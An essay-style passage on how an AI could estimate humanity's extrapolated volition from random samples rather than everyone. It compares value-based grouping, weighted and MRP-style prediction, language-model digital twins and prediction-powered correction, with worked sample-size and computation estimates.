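These parts can form a procedure for estimating everyone's volition from a sample. It begins with a list of everyone alive on a fixed date. No complete register of humanity exists, so the builders would probably have to pick districts at random, with chances proportional to their populations, and then list the people in those districts. Phlebas suggested a lottery that anyone could enter, so that nobody would be forced to take part. But people who trust an AI project enough to volunteer may want different things from those who don't, and small children cannot volunteer.

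Someone selected for the sample may still refuse to take part. Replacing her with a willing neighbour would bring back the bias of a volunteer lottery. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes language models as possible "proxy citizens" to fill gaps in participation. If the AI used a proxy for her, it should treat the proxy's answers as very uncertain, because profiles of this kind performed so badly in the Korean tests. She might also object to the proxy.

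Before choosing the random seed for the lottery, the builders should publish a fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry, so that nobody can adjust the list to suit the draw. The lottery should select several separate panels at once, for example ten panels of 1,000 people.

The AI then fully extrapolates each person along Arbital's three directions, together with the companions she would grow up with. It runs each extrapolation several times to measure how much the results vary, and it records her conclusions before she meets the rest of the panel. These records serve the same purpose as the first survey in a deliberative poll.

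After that, the extrapolated people deliberate in small random groups, which gives them some of the growing up together that Yudkowsky wants. A week of meetings adds about 0.04% to the fifty years the AI has already modelled for each person, so it could repeat the week a hundred times, with different groups and briefings, for about 4% more computation. It should also run versions in which people think alone or just answer the questions again. Without these controls, it could not tell whether people had changed their minds because of one another's arguments.

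Choosing people at random does not settle how to combine their preferences. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, define the "will of humanity" as every person's considered preferences over all possible futures. They represent it as a matrix with a row for each person, and leave open how to turn the matrix into a single decision. A sample amounts to a few thousand rows of that matrix. The builders should fix the rule for combining them before seeing any results. They could also apply several rules and have the AI act only where the answers agree.

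Finally, the AI compares the panels. Suppose 80% of humanity would support some proposal after reflection. Two random panels of 1,000 people who have not met would differ by less than 3.5 percentage points about 95% of the time. If their answers were that close before the meetings but 15 points apart afterwards, the discussions probably caused the gap. Repeating the week with new groups would show whether the outcome depends on who is on a panel or on the order in which they speak. If it depends on either, the AI should treat humanity as undecided and take no action on the proposal.

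Extrapolating ten panels of 1,000 people would take about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations at the middle estimate for a brain, within the range that Epoch AI projected for a training run in 2030. With 200 fully modelled companions for each person, the total rises to about 3.2 × 10³⁰, roughly ten times the top of that range. Dividing the 10,000 people into ten panels adds a check and takes almost no more computation than extrapolating them as a single panel. The AI can still pool the panels' answers.

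Agreement between panels shows that the result does not depend much on who was drawn, but the result could still be wrong. Jang and colleagues used seven questions for discussions. On six of them, groups ended with similar opinions whether everyone began on one side, everyone began on the other, or the group began evenly split. On five of the seven, the real population's opinion lay outside the range of the groups' final opinions. Ten panels extrapolated with one faulty method could likewise agree closely on a wrong answer. To detect such a fault, the builders would need to try at least two methods, developed by separate teams, on the same people.

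## The case for grouping people by their values

A random panel of 1,000 will include many people who want similar things for similar reasons. Extrapolating each of them for fifty years repeats a lot of work. The AI could instead sort humanity into groups with similar values and fully extrapolate one or two people from each. How much work this avoids depends on whether people who agree now would still agree after long reflection.

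### Positions instead of people

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer gave this idea a democratic justification in their article *Discursive Representation* (2008). They argued that a democracy can represent discourses as well as persons. A discourse in this sense is a shared way of understanding the world, with its own assumptions and typical arguments. People who share one discourse may see a forest as a stock of timber, while people who share another see it as a wilderness with value of its own. Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed a chamber where each member would speak for one discourse. They thought this especially suitable for international questions, where no clear electorate exists.

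The proposal makes sense for a panel that deliberates, because a second person making the same argument adds little to the discussion, while a missing argument may change the result. A random panel of 20 has a 12% chance of including nobody from a given tenth of the population, and a chamber of discourses would avoid this omission.

But CEV also needs a count of the people on each side, which such a chamber cannot provide. An outlook with three billion adherents and one with three million would each get one seat.

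One way to find the discourses is Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson devised in the 1930s. A researcher collects statements people make about a topic and picks a few dozen. Each participant sorts them on a grid from "most disagree" to "most agree". The grid has few places at the ends, so participants have to decide what matters most to them. The researcher then calculates how similar the participants' rankings are to one another and uses factor analysis to find a few typical rankings that account for the similarities. Each typical ranking is a shared viewpoint, and a participant may match one closely or several in part. Most studies involve a few dozen people, picked for variety, so they can show that a viewpoint exists but not how common it is.

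### How Polis finds groups

Polis, an online platform for public consultations, sorts much larger numbers of people into groups. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but cannot reply to them. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The software finds the directions in which the votes differ most, places every participant on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into a few clusters, so participants don't have to declare which group they belong to.

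Polis then scores each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agrees with it, with a small correction for groups that have cast few votes. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and another contains 20%. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one agree with a statement, 74% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36.

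This resembles coherence, because strong opposition in any group keeps the score low. Unlike coherence, it ignores group size, so a cluster of 2% can block a statement as effectively as a cluster of 50%. Like an ordinary opinion poll, Polis also doesn't measure how strong each wish is.

### A few archetypes for a whole city

The closest computational precedent is a simulation of New York during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wanted a language model to decide whether each of 8.4 million simulated residents would isolate at home and whether they would work. Asking the model about every resident at every step would have taken far too much computation.

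They therefore sorted the residents into "archetypes", each a combination of traits such as age band, sex, income and location. They asked the model the same question several times for each archetype and used the share of "yes" answers as a probability. Each resident's decision was a random draw with that probability, so two members of an archetype could behave differently. In one test, 400 queries were enough to produce a weekly decision about work for the whole population. The simulated changes in employment correlated positively with official figures in three of New York's five boroughs.

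In a second test, the researchers allowed 300 queries per step and compared three ways of forecasting infections and unemployment. The errors below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Simulated population | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million residents with archetypes | 24.6 | 95 |
| 8.4 million residents following hand-written rules | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| 300 individually queried residents, scaled up | 57.0 | 4,312 |

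Groups covering everyone did much better here than a small sample of individuals, partly because 300 people cannot reproduce an epidemic that spreads through a city of millions. That limitation is little evidence of how well they represent the city's opinions.

Chopra and colleagues did not compare archetypes with 8.4 million individually queried residents, so they did not measure how much grouping itself reduced accuracy. It could hardly have done so in their design, because each prompt included only a few traits and residents with the same traits had identical prompts. A detailed model of a person's mind would contain far more information, and no two people would be interchangeable. The archetypes were also demographic groups, not value groups. The method in *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) also lets residents move to a different archetype during a simulation, for example when they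 lose a job.

### What grouping loses

A later paper by another team, *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), does measure the loss. The team built up to 10 million simulated people from the profiles of about 90,000 World Values Survey respondents. Over eight rounds, the simulated people received news of an imaginary chemical attack on a subway and chose among five responses. The team grouped them by profile, queried a language model about some members of each group, and estimated the others' responses from their nearest queried neighbours. They also queried the model directly about people with unusual profiles, and used random checks to correct the totals.

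Querying everyone took 80 million calls to the model, while the shortcut took about 210,000, or 381 times fewer. Running time fell only about ninefold, from 9.6 days to 27 hours, because sorting the population and other processing took most of the remaining time. The shortcut's final distribution of opinions differed from the full simulation's by 0.094, on a scale where 0 means identical. Another method, which copied one representative's answer to everyone in the group, made more calls and differed by 0.191.

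In a smaller test with 10,000 people and a fixed budget of 15,500 calls, giving everyone in a group the majority answer of its queried members produced a difference of 0.167. Keeping the full range of answers within each group reduced it to 0.016. So if 60% of a group would support something after reflection, the AI should record 60% support and not treat the group as unanimous.

Even the full method gave only 54% of the 10 million people the same answer as the full simulation did, but the errors largely cancelled out in the total. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar result for language models standing in for people in a repeated cooperation game: the models could match the group's behaviour without matching how individuals adapted. CEV concerns the population, so errors about individuals don't rule the method out. But getting one total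 right is weak evidence that the next will be right, because the errors on the next question may all point the same way.

Simulating larger populations is possible if a smaller model replaces the language model. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) used a small trained model for most of its simulated people, and in a check on 10,000 of them, opinions followed "qualitatively consistent" paths. When Zheng and colleagues adapted that approach to their own 10 million simulated people, the difference from the full simulation was 0.264, nearly three times that of their own method. All these comparisons test whether a shortcut reproduces a language model's output, not whether the model is right about people, let alone about people after fifty years of reflection.

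### How alike the members have to be

A short calculation shows when grouping is worthwhile. Suppose the AI divides humanity into k groups of equal size and fully extrapolates one random member of each. Let σ² be the variance of everyone's extrapolated answers to some question, and R² the share of that variance that group membership explains. Members of the same group then differ with an average variance of (1 − R²)σ². Averaging k of them gives an estimate with

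error variance = (1 − R²)σ²/k.

A simple random sample of n people has an error variance of σ²/n, so the groups are as accurate as a random sample of k/(1 − R²) people. For 100 groups, this gives the following sample sizes.

| R² | Random sample with the same accuracy as 100 groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |

Grouping people by their values reduces the number the AI must extrapolate by orders of magnitude only if members of the same group nearly always give the same answer. On a yes-or-no question that divides humanity evenly, about 399 of every 400 members of each group would have to agree after reflection for the groups to explain 99% of the variance in answers (an R² of 0.99). Most of the reduction comes from random sampling, which requires no knowledge of groups. If the AI already needs only a random sample of 1,000 people, groups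 with an R² of 0.2 would let it extrapolate 800 instead.

The AI also needs the size of each group. It could estimate the sizes by giving a short questionnaire to m random people, but this adds about R²σ²/m to the error variance. With 1,000 questionnaires and an R² of 0.99, the 100 groups would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 920 people. With a million questionnaires, they would be as accurate as one of 9,900. Questionnaires take far less computation than fifty years of reflection, but someone has to collect them from people all over the world.

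If the AI extrapolates only one person per group, it also can't measure how much members differ. It needs at least two from each group to estimate R². If it can extrapolate more people, Zheng and colleagues recommend making the number from each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the square root of a score for how uncertain its answers are. A large group whose members keep diverging would therefore get more places than a small, uniform one.

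They also point out that no method can save computation without some assumption about the people it skips. Two populations could be identical in everyone the AI examines and differ in everyone else. Choosing the most typical member of each group doesn't protect against this, but choosing members at random does, because every person then has a chance of being examined.

### A single generic human

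The extreme case is a single group containing everyone. Yudkowsky briefly considers extrapolating "an idealized generic human", perhaps with an initial push towards altruism. He suggests this as a fallback if most people's extrapolated volitions turned out to be unkind, not as a way to save computation. Another fallback is an imaginary civilisation of genetically varied people who are all unusually nice.

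Manfred's suggestion that human differences are small departures from a common model gives some support to using a generic human. If people's answers to a question barely vary (σ² is close to zero), as is presumably the case for whether people should starve, one person is enough. But a single model cannot show which questions are like this, because that requires comparing different people's answers. The AI would first have to extrapolate a varied panel, which would already answer the question without the generic human.

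Extrapolating a generic human also causes an error that random sampling avoids, because the generic human may not match any real person. Imagine ten people rated from 0 to 10 on how much they care about animals. Six start at 4 and four start at 9, so their average is 6. Suppose that, after reflection, anyone who starts above 5 will decide that humanity should stop eating meat, and nobody else will. The average person ends up in favour, so an AI that extrapolates only her finds complete agreement, although six of the ten real people would have disagreed.

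Extrapolating an average person gives the same answer as averaging extrapolated people only if reflection changes answers linearly. For a smooth response f, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) approximates the gap between the two as ½f″s², where f″ measures how sharply the response curves at the average and s² is the variance of whatever people are responding to. Dividing people into narrower groups reduces the gap, since halving the spread within a group cuts that group's gap to about a quarter.

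Itkin tested this with formulas fitted to a language model's decisions in a simulated economy. Each household saw a slightly different version of economic conditions, and Itkin predicted the total from a single average view. Spending responded almost in a straight line, so by Itkin's calculation the prediction would keep improving up to a population of about 25,000. Decisions about whether to work levelled off as conditions changed, so predictions of them stopped improving at about 29 households, and the error stayed the same from 100 to 3,200 households. Moral reflection probably includes many sharper changes, such as losing a faith or accepting an argument that alters all later reasoning. The remedy is to extrapolate real members of a group and then average the results.

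### Groups that come apart

R² in the formula describes extrapolated answers, but the AI has to form its groups before it has those answers. Suppose Ana and Ben both oppose editing the genes of embryos and vote the same way on every statement in a Polis consultation, so grouping by votes would put them together. Ana thinks the procedure is dangerous, while Ben thinks people have no right to design their children. If both learn that it is safe, Ana changes her mind and Ben doesn't. Two people in opposing groups could also end up agreeing, if they disagree about nuclear power only because they have different beliefs about radiation.

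A few changes of mind are enough to remove most of the benefit. If 100 groups are each unanimous today, half for a proposal and half against, R² is 1 for present opinions. If reflection reverses the view of one member in ten in each group, R² falls to 0.64 and the 100 groups are worth 278 random people. If it reverses one in five, they are worth 156. There is some separate evidence on how often reflection has such effects and whether it brings people together or drives them apart.

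The AI could group people by their reasons as well as their conclusions, which would separate Ana from Ben. It could also regroup them partway through, much as Chopra's residents change archetype, but it can find out who changes groups only by extrapolating individuals. It might fully extrapolate a random pilot panel to find out which of today's answers best predict the final ones. A pilot of 1,000 people would be as large as the sample that grouping was supposed to replace, so this makes sense only if the AI will reuse the groups for many later decisions.

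If the AI draws members from each group at random and knows the group sizes, bad grouping does little harm. In the worst case, R² is zero and 100 groups work about as well as 100 people chosen at random.

### Whoever chooses the questions

Any grouping depends on what people are asked. If 25 of 30 statements concern taxes and one concerns animals, the groups will reflect people's views on taxes, and each will include both vegetarians and butchers. The researcher picks the statements in a Q study, and the designers of the New York simulation decided which traits defined an archetype. Polis gives participants more control because they write statements themselves, but organisers can supply the first ones and remove others.

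The number of groups can also change which statement ranks first. Suppose statement X has 90% support in one group and 50% in another, while statement Y has 60% and 70%. Under Polis's scoring rule, X scores 0.45 and Y scores 0.42, so X ranks first. If the second group is then split into two groups with the same levels of support as before, X falls to 0.225 and Y to 0.294, so Y ranks first even though nobody has changed a vote. In a case like this, anyone who could set the number of groups after seeing the votes could choose which statement wins.

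If programmers searched through acceptable versions of the extrapolation for the one they liked best, Yudkowsky would call it gerrymandering, and he would allow them about three attempts in all. The same limit could apply to ways of grouping people. Before extrapolating anyone, the builders could publish the questions used to group people, the clustering method and the number of groups. They could also let people in many countries propose questions.

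They could also avoid scores that depend on how many groups there are. If the AI weights each group by its true size and draws members at random from within it, a poor choice of questions makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it toward anyone.

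## The case for predicting everyone from a weighted sample

An AI that knows the true size of each group can also correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. A more ambitious plan uses the sample to predict everyone else's answers. The AI would fully extrapolate a few people, look for patterns linking their final answers to facts it already had about them, and apply those patterns to the people it skipped.

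### Counting some people more than others

Suppose the AI has extrapolated 1,000 people, 900 from one half of humanity and 100 from the other. After reflection, 80% of the first half and 40% of the second support some proposal. If the sample reflects those shares, its unweighted average support is 76%, although support across humanity is 60%.

Weighting corrects the average to 60%. Each person's weight is her group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, in the first half and 0.5/0.1, or 5, in the second.

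The repair costs precision, because half of the result now depends on only 100 people. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

effective size = (Σw)²/Σw².

The weights here add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. The formula assumes that answers vary about equally in both halves. Using the middle estimate for a brain's computation, the uneven sample wastes about 10²⁷ operations, the number needed to extrapolate the other 640 people.

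Weighting also assumes that, within each group, the people in the sample resemble the people it missed. Each of the 100 stands for 41 million others. If all 100 live in cities and trust AI projects, a weight of 5 counts their answers five times but adds no information about villagers who refused to take part. Using smaller groups makes the assumption more believable, but soon many groups contain nobody from the sample.

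### A poll of Xbox players

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, lets researchers divide a population into very small groups without needing a respondent in each. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) tested it on a highly unrepresentative sample in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. For 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election, users of Microsoft's Xbox games console could say whom they would vote for. Of the 345,858 people who answered, 93% were men and 65% were under 30, compared with 47% and 19% of voters. Their raw answers implied a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

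The researchers adjusted the answers in three steps:

1. They divided voters into cells, one for every combination of sex, race, age band, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This made 176,256 cells, with an average of about two respondents in each.
2. They estimated support for Obama in every cell with a regression that adds up an effect for each trait, such as being over 65 or living in Ohio. The model pulls an effect towards the average if few respondents have the trait. An empty cell still gets an estimate, from people who share some of its traits.
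3. They multiplied each cell's estimate by the cell's share of the electorate and added up the results. This is the post-stratification. The shares came from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the actual result. The average error across the states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points. Even among women over 65, who are not typical Xbox players, Obama's estimated support was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the exit poll. The estimate for white moderates was less accurate, overstating their support for Obama by 7 points.

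An AI extrapolating volitions would lack much of what made this work. Wang and colleagues knew each respondent's party and previous vote, which strongly predict the next vote. *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, a 2025 review of adjustment methods, describes MRP as one way of predicting the answers of people a survey missed, and lists such strongly related variables as a condition for it to succeed. Nobody knows which present traits predict a person's views after fifty years of reflection, and no exit poll measures how common those traits are across humanity.

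Even in the Xbox data, people in the same cell could differ in ways that affected the estimate. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) adjusted the answers for demographic differences and still found the same steep fall in Obama's support after the first debate that telephone polls had shown. Much of the fall came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates rather than from voters changing their minds. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) adds that a poll open to volunteers "lacks a theoretical foundation", so its margins of error have no clear meaning. The AI can avoid that problem by drawing its sample at random and using the model only to make the estimate more precise.

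The Xbox study also extrapolates on a small scale. People don't always vote the way they say they will weeks before an election, so Wang and colleagues compared polls with results from the 2000, 2004 and 2008 elections and learned, for example, that early leads tend to shrink. The AI has no earlier cases of humanity reflecting to learn from, so it would need a pilot panel.

### Predicting one person at a time

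MRP gives everyone in a cell the same prediction. A language model can use far more of what is known about a person, including what she says in her own words.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. They gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and the researchers left each person's answers to these out of the prompt. Participants also repeated the survey two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

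| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| Smaller language model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
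| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts added about one point to the score the AI could get by giving everyone the most common answer, and interviews added about ten. Researchers often divide such scores by how consistent people are in their own answers. On that scale, giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, and a raw score of 72.8% becomes 92%.

The last two models in the table come closest to the plan for CEV, because they predicted each participant's answer after learning from other participants' answers to the same question. The AI would have examples of this kind after fully extrapolating a few people. With such examples, decision trees, a fairly ordinary statistical method, did as well as a leading language model.

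The simulations did worse at predicting actions. In five games played for real money, no prompted version predicted choices better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice, and interviews didn't help. People's accounts of their lives may not reveal how they behave when generosity costs them money.

Park and colleagues also compared the overall pattern of simulated and real answers. When the simulations used interviews and surveys, their answers varied 87% as much as real ones. Simulated attitudes also followed political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.26 for real attitudes. An AI looking for coherence could therefore miss some strong dissent and see humanity as more neatly divided into camps than it is.

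Five experiments tested how people respond to a change in what they read or are told, which is closer to what extrapolation has to predict. The simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison by Cui and colleagues, covering 156 experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Fifty years of reflection involves a great deal of new knowledge, and a predictor with this fault would exaggerate how much that knowledge changes people.

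### Unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a language model given detailed records of one real person. One public collection, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins' accuracy was about 0.72 in their first test, or 88% of people's accuracy in repeating their own answers.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) added the comparisons missing from that test. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring by algorithm to luxury goods, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers. They scored accuracy by the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, with 1 as a perfect score. Twins given the full record of hundreds of personal answers scored 0.748, barely more than twins given 14 demographic facts (0.746) or a model given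 no information about the person (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629.

The full records helped the twins rank people, but only weakly. The average correlation between a person's answer and her twin's was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts alone. The twins' answers varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Newer base models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

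Park and colleagues got better results partly because their interviews and surveys covered much the same subjects as their test. They judge that the interviews directly answered about one test question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about things that their participants' records hardly covered. Such records contain even less about what someone would want after long reflection, so Peng and colleagues' weaker result is probably the better guide to what present methods could do for CEV.

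Predicting groups is easier than predicting individuals, but there is less to gain from it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On questions left out of its training, but from surveys it had trained on, a purpose-built system had an error of 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a demographic statistical model and 5.6% for using the national figure. On entirely new questions, the purpose-built system had an error of 4.7% and Claude Opus 5.5, which had no special training, had 3.3%, so a predictor trained on familiar questions can lose its advantage on unfamiliar ones.

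The results also depend on small choices by whoever builds the simulation. Cummins (2025) tried 252 defensible ways of generating simulated respondents and found that a few decisions could dramatically change how well the respondents matched real people. A builder who could choose a method after seeing the results could steer CEV toward the outcome they preferred.

### A billion predictions can be worth ten people

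*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people support a proposal, but a language model answering on their behalf supports it 60% of the time. With six simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18, it has narrowed around 60% and no longer includes the true 40%, and further answers make the wrong figure look more certain.

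To fix this, they test the model on similar questions that real people have already answered, and find how many simulated answers it can contribute before the truth falls outside its margins of error too often. For yes-or-no questions, they interpret that number as how many real people the model is worth. Peng and colleagues used a simpler calculation and found that their twins' averages were about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen humans. If predictions of reflective answers had errors of the same size, the AI would learn about as much from predicting all 8.2 billion people as from fully extrapolating ten of them.

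Higher accuracy wouldn't necessarily solve this. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When an analysis treated those labels as real data, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the errors were related to the thing under study. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that simulated answers "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions", and CEV's decisions would be among the most consequential.

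### Correcting the predictions

The predictions are much more useful if the AI also measures how wrong they are. It can make a quick prediction for everyone, fully extrapolate a few people chosen at random, and use those results to correct the total. Survey statisticians have long used a similar method, called two-phase sampling, with a cheap measurement of many people and an expensive one of a random subset. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a version for machine-learning models. The method gives valid margins of error without any assumption about how good the model is.

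Let f be the cheap prediction for a person and Y her fully extrapolated answer. The simplest estimate is

average of f over everyone + average of (Y − f) over the sample.

Suppose the low-compute model predicts that 70% of humanity would support a proposal. It predicts 71% support among the 1,000 people in the sample, but fully extrapolating those people gives 55%. The model overstates support by 16 points in the sample, so the AI subtracts 16 from 70 and reports 54%.

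This works even if the model is badly biased, because a random sample reveals the bias. But a model whose errors vary a great deal from person to person makes the estimate less precise. If cheap and full answers vary equally and have a correlation of only 0.2, the correction needs 1,600 people to match the precision of 1,000 people with no predictions at all. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a factor λ that sets how much the predictions count:

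estimate = average Y in the sample + λ × (average f over everyone − average f in the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the simple estimate, and with λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. The AI sets λ from the data, close to zero if the predictions turn out to be useless. In a large sample, the best λ leaves an error variance of

(1 − ρ²)σ²/n,

where n is the number of people fully extrapolated and ρ is the correlation between cheap and full answers. This is the formula for grouping by values with ρ² in place of R², since a group is in effect a crude predictor that expects the same answer from all its members.

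| Correlation between cheap and full answers | People needed to match a random sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the AI needs to extrapolate about a fifth as many people. At 0.2, the average correlation Peng and colleagues found, it needs to extrapolate only 40 fewer people per 1,000.

Results with real data are nearer the top of the table. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) argue for treating human answers as the gold standard and model predictions as extra observations that may be informative. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, roughly what the formula gives for a correlation of one third. Another team gained up to 14% on two large social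 surveys. The largest gain in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) was equivalent to making the sample nearly 50% larger, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

A more capable AI would predict better, but spread limits how much better, because no prediction can match two runs of Fred's future that end in different answers. For its predictions to reach a correlation of 0.9 with people's final answers, what the AI knows about them beforehand has to account for at least 81% of the variation in those answers. Opinions aren't completely stable even now. When people answered the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, their responses to questions with ordered answers had a correlation of 0.76. Fifty years of growing up may leave far more to chance, or far less if reflection removes the effect of passing moods.

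The correction also requires a random sample, or at least one in which each person's chance of selection is known, so that weights can adjust for unequal chances. The AI can't correct the model with the same people it trained the model on, because a model that had memorised their answers would appear to make no mistakes. It could divide the sample into five parts, train on four, measure the errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test.

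Hullman and colleagues caution that by the time researchers have enough human answers to measure the model's bias reliably, those answers may be all they need. This is often true of ordinary surveys. The method suits CEV better because each full answer takes far more computation than a prediction.

### What the predictions cost

A language model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Predicting one such answer for every living person takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as extrapolating one person for fifty years at the middle estimate of a brain's computation. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the full answers, they save the AI from extrapolating 810 people out of 1,000. At a correlation of 0.2, they still save it from extrapolating 40 people, for the same computation as extrapolating one.

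The interviews by Park and colleagues averaged 6,491 words, or about 8,700 tokens. Processing an interview that long for every living person would bring the total computation to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, equal to ten full extrapolations. Collecting the interviews would be much harder. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and paying everyone alive that much would cost $492 billion.

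A fully extrapolated person can answer a thousand questions with little extra computation, but the predictive model has to predict everyone's answer to each new question. Doing this for a thousand questions would take 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, as much as extrapolating the original 1,000 people.

The AI can avoid nearly all of this interviewing and computation by making predictions for a large random sample instead of for everyone. If N people receive predictions and the fully extrapolated people are a random subset of them, sampling adds ρ²σ²/N to the error variance, just as estimating group sizes from questionnaires did. With 190 full extrapolations, a correlation of 0.9 and predictions for a million people, the increase is less than 0.1%, so predicting the other 8.2 billion people would barely improve the estimate of a single worldwide figure. Interviewing the million would cost $60 million,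 and making predictions for a thousand questions would take about 2 × 10²³ operations.

It could still be useful for describing smaller populations, but then one worldwide correction isn't enough. Suppose the model overstates support by 10 points in one country and understates it by 10 in another of the same size. The errors cancel in the total, so the correction is zero and both countries' figures stay wrong. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis, 2025) divides the population into parts by people's traits and corrects each part separately. On ecology, astronomy and census data, this gave narrower margins of error than a single correction. Each part needs its own fully extrapolated people. A random 190 would include, on average, only about two from a country with 1% of the world's population, too few to estimate how far off the predictions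 for that country are.

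## How many people are enough

The number of people the AI has to extrapolate fully depends on how exact the answer must be, and hardly at all on how many people are alive. Suppose a share p of humanity would support some proposal after reflection. For a random sample of n people from a population of N, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

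Only the second factor contains the population size. It is 0.95 for 1,000 people from a town of 10,000 and 0.99999994 for 1,000 people from all of humanity, so the town's sample is only about 5% more precise. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) compares this to tasting soup. If the soup is well stirred, one spoonful is enough to judge a pot of any size, and random selection is the equivalent of stirring.

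### From one answer to a million

Yudkowsky's example of an adequate answer was 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree. Chance errors stay within z = 2.576 standard errors 99% of the time, so with p = 0.8 and a margin of e = 0.02, the AI needs

n = z²p(1 − p)/e² = 2.576² × 0.16/0.0004 ≈ 2,650 people.

This assumes that each person's extrapolation is perfect. At the middle estimate for a brain, the computation takes about 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations, a little more than four training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's. A margin of one point would take four times as many people.

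A question that splits humanity evenly requires a sample of 4,150 people for the same two-point margin, while one on which 99% agree requires only about 165. Yudkowsky guesses that people's volitions are more likely to converge when the need is more obvious. If he is right, the most urgent questions will also take the least computation, because they require the smallest samples.

An AI that answered a million questions this way would expect about 10,000 of its answers to miss by more than the margin. To get them all right at once, it can use Hoeffding's bound, a standard result that holds for any value of p. The chance that a sample average is off by e or more is less than 2exp(−2ne²). For a million questions, the chance of even one such miss is at most a million times larger. Setting that total to 1% gives

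n = ln(2 × 10⁸)/(2 × 0.02²) ≈ 24,000 people.

Part of the increase from 2,650 arises because the bound is conservative and requires 6,600 people even for one question. Multiplying the number of questions by another thousand adds only 8,600 people. The guarantee also holds if the AI looks through all million results and acts on the most striking one. It doesn't cover a question that the AI invents after seeing the sample's answers.

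### Close results

Sometimes the AI needs only the winner, not the exact level of support. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2015) calculates how many random votes are enough to find it. The margin of victory is the smallest number of votes that would have to change to produce a different winner. If that margin is a share ε of all votes, and the chance of naming the wrong winner must stay below δ, the sample for a two-way vote has to grow in proportion to (1/ε²) × log(1/δ). This sample size doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, and no other way of choosing votes can improve on this rate. But if a single vote could change the winner, the AI has to count every vote, because a sample might miss that one.

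The following table applies the standard error formula to a choice between two options.

| True support for the leading option | Sample that finds the winner with 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60% | 130 |
| 51% | 13,500 |
| 50.1% | 1.35 million |
| 50.01% | 133 million |
| 50.001% | 5.1 billion |

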